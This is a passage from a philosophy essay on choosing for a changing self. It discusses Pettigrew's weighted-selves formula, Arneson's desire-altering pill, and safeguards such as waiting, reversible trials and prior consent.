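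The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that we can treat our future values like anything else we are unsure of, by giving probabilities to the different possibilities and averaging. Ana's friend could start from what former patients say. But this doesn't tell him whether to judge the operation by what he values now or by what he will value afterwards. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes using both, by taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves:

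*U*(*x*) = *w*₁ × *u*past(*x*) + *w*₂ × *u*present(*x*) + *w*₃ × *u*future(*x*).

The weights add up to 1. Here is how it might work for the young Russian, with invented numbers. We assume that his ideals will fade, because otherwise he would give the land away without any document.

| Self | Value of giving the land away | Value of keeping it | Weights favouring the present | Weights favouring the future |
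|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy who admired his father's estate | 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The young socialist | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The middle-aged landowner | 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the weights that favour the present, giving the land away scores 0.3 + 5 + 0.4 = 5.7 and keeping it scores 0.6 + 0 + 3.2 = 3.8, so he should sign. With the other weights, giving it away scores 3.9 and keeping it scores 5.4, so he shouldn't.

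The method makes the disagreement precise, but the answer depends on the weights, and the young socialist and the landowner would choose different ones. It also requires a unit of value that means the same for all three selves, which is hard to find when a man has changed his mind about what is worth measuring.

### The pill

Another difficulty arises when a choice changes a person so that they will approve of it. Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would instantly change his desires. In one variant, he is happily married and loves his friends, his work in philosophy and mountain biking, and he would go on loving them if he didn't take the pill. The pill would make him want only to learn about the world. He would leave everyone, spend his days reading science, and be even more satisfied with his life. Nobody has deceived him about any of this, and he doesn't want the pill.

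If welfare depends only on how satisfied someone is, a man would be better off taking a pill that made him more satisfied with a life he now considers much worse than his own. Pettigrew's formula, which takes a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves value each option, can lead to the same result. Suppose the man now values his life at 9 without the pill and 1 with it, and ignore his past selves. If he refuses the pill, his future self will also value his life at 9, so with equal weights refusing scores 9. If he takes it and his future self values his life at 10, taking it scores 5.5, and he should refuse. But if a stronger pill raises that 10 to 18, taking it scores 9.5. Unless the formula gives his future self no weight, making that self satisfied enough can outweigh any loss to the present man.

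One way to avoid this is to hold that we have reason to satisfy preferences but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. The desires that would count in favour of the pill will exist only if he takes it, so he neglects nobody's wishes by refusing. Zinke was looking for a reason to satisfy people's existing preferences rather than replace them, and this principle provides one. Someone who values only preference satisfaction won't accept it, though.

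Arneson took a different position on his own case. He thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then it is unclear why we should, for the friend's sake, stop anyone from slipping it into his drink. It seems more natural to say that the friend has lost a great deal, even if he now laughs at the suggestion.

The principle still permits changes that people want. Someone who is afraid of flying might take a pill to get rid of the fear, because her present preferences favour it. The principle also permits people to correct their mistakes about what they will enjoy. It rules out using the new preferences as the only justification for creating them.

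Reflection differs from the pill because an argument gives a person something to assess and perhaps reject, while the pill works whether or not there is any reason for the change. If a book convinced the man that science mattered more than his marriage, we might think he was wrong, but he could at least give his wife a reason for leaving.

### Why keeping a preference isn't neutral

Someone who decides at 20 never to reconsider, because these cases make reflection look risky, gives their 20-year-old self complete authority over the rest of their life. In Pettigrew's terms, they have set their present self's weight at 1 and every other self's at 0, and that weighting is as much a choice as any other.

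Preferences also change without reflection, through age, friends, illness and advertising. Years of pain may already have made Ana's friend more cautious and less fond of company. If he refuses to think about what he wants, he keeps any such changes.

The history of morality is also evidence that reflection improves preferences. People once saw nothing wrong in beating children or burning heretics, and many of those who changed their minds did so partly by thinking about it. Opposition to slavery is the usual example, whatever part mistaken beliefs played in it. A sceptic can answer that we call these changes improvements because we are the ones who changed, and that an inquisitor would call them a decline.

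That answer works less well when people changed by applying standards they already had. A schoolmaster who canes boys for their own good, and then finds that it makes them frightened and no more diligent, can see that he should stop. He doesn't need new values to see this, and his younger self could have followed the reasoning. A change that introduces a new concern is harder to defend, as when someone who has never cared about fish begins to. The earlier self might find nothing in it to agree with, and we have to judge the concern on its merits.

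Dai's warning about selective nihilism applies here, because people can also discard good values through reasoning that seems just as respectable. So the record supports reflection in general but doesn't guarantee any particular result.

### Small steps, trials and consent

The simplest safeguard is to wait. If the women with the posters had waited a few weeks before choosing, their usual tastes might have returned by then. Waiting protects people against the passing effects of an argument or a mood, but not against lasting changes.

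Changing in small steps gives people a chance to stop, but each step needs approval only from the person as he was just before it. A man could move from generosity to complete selfishness in 50 steps, each of which seemed trivial to him at the time. To prevent this, he would have to compare each new position with where he started, perhaps by keeping a written record of his original values or asking a friend who remembers them.

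Small steps also help only if he can go back. The reversal would have to be automatic, because a man who had taken Arneson's pill wouldn't want an antidote. He could take a version that wore off after a month, and then decide, with his old desires restored and his memories intact, whether he had been missing something. This would also reduce Paul's problem, since the man would know something about what the other life was like. But nobody can try having a child for a month, and a month may be too short to reveal what is wrong with a life.

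Requiring the earlier self's consent gives much stronger protection, and it is what the young Russian wanted from his wife. It would stop the pill, but it would also let an inquisitor forbid his older self to become merciful, so as a general rule it brings back niplav's conflict with moral growth. A weaker version requires the earlier self's consent only to the process, not to the result. The inquisitor might agree to hear out a heretic without agreeing to be persuaded, and he would then have no complaint if the heretic persuaded him. The young Russian could have asked his wife to revoke the document only if his older self gave reasons unrelated to his own comfort.

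Ana's friend is in a better position than any of them if a drug can roughly reproduce the condition the operation would leave him in. He could take it for a week, climb some stairs, sleep, see whether he still cares when Ana is upset, and decide after it wears off. If he then wanted the operation, his decision would take into account how he felt both when he minded the pain and when he didn't.
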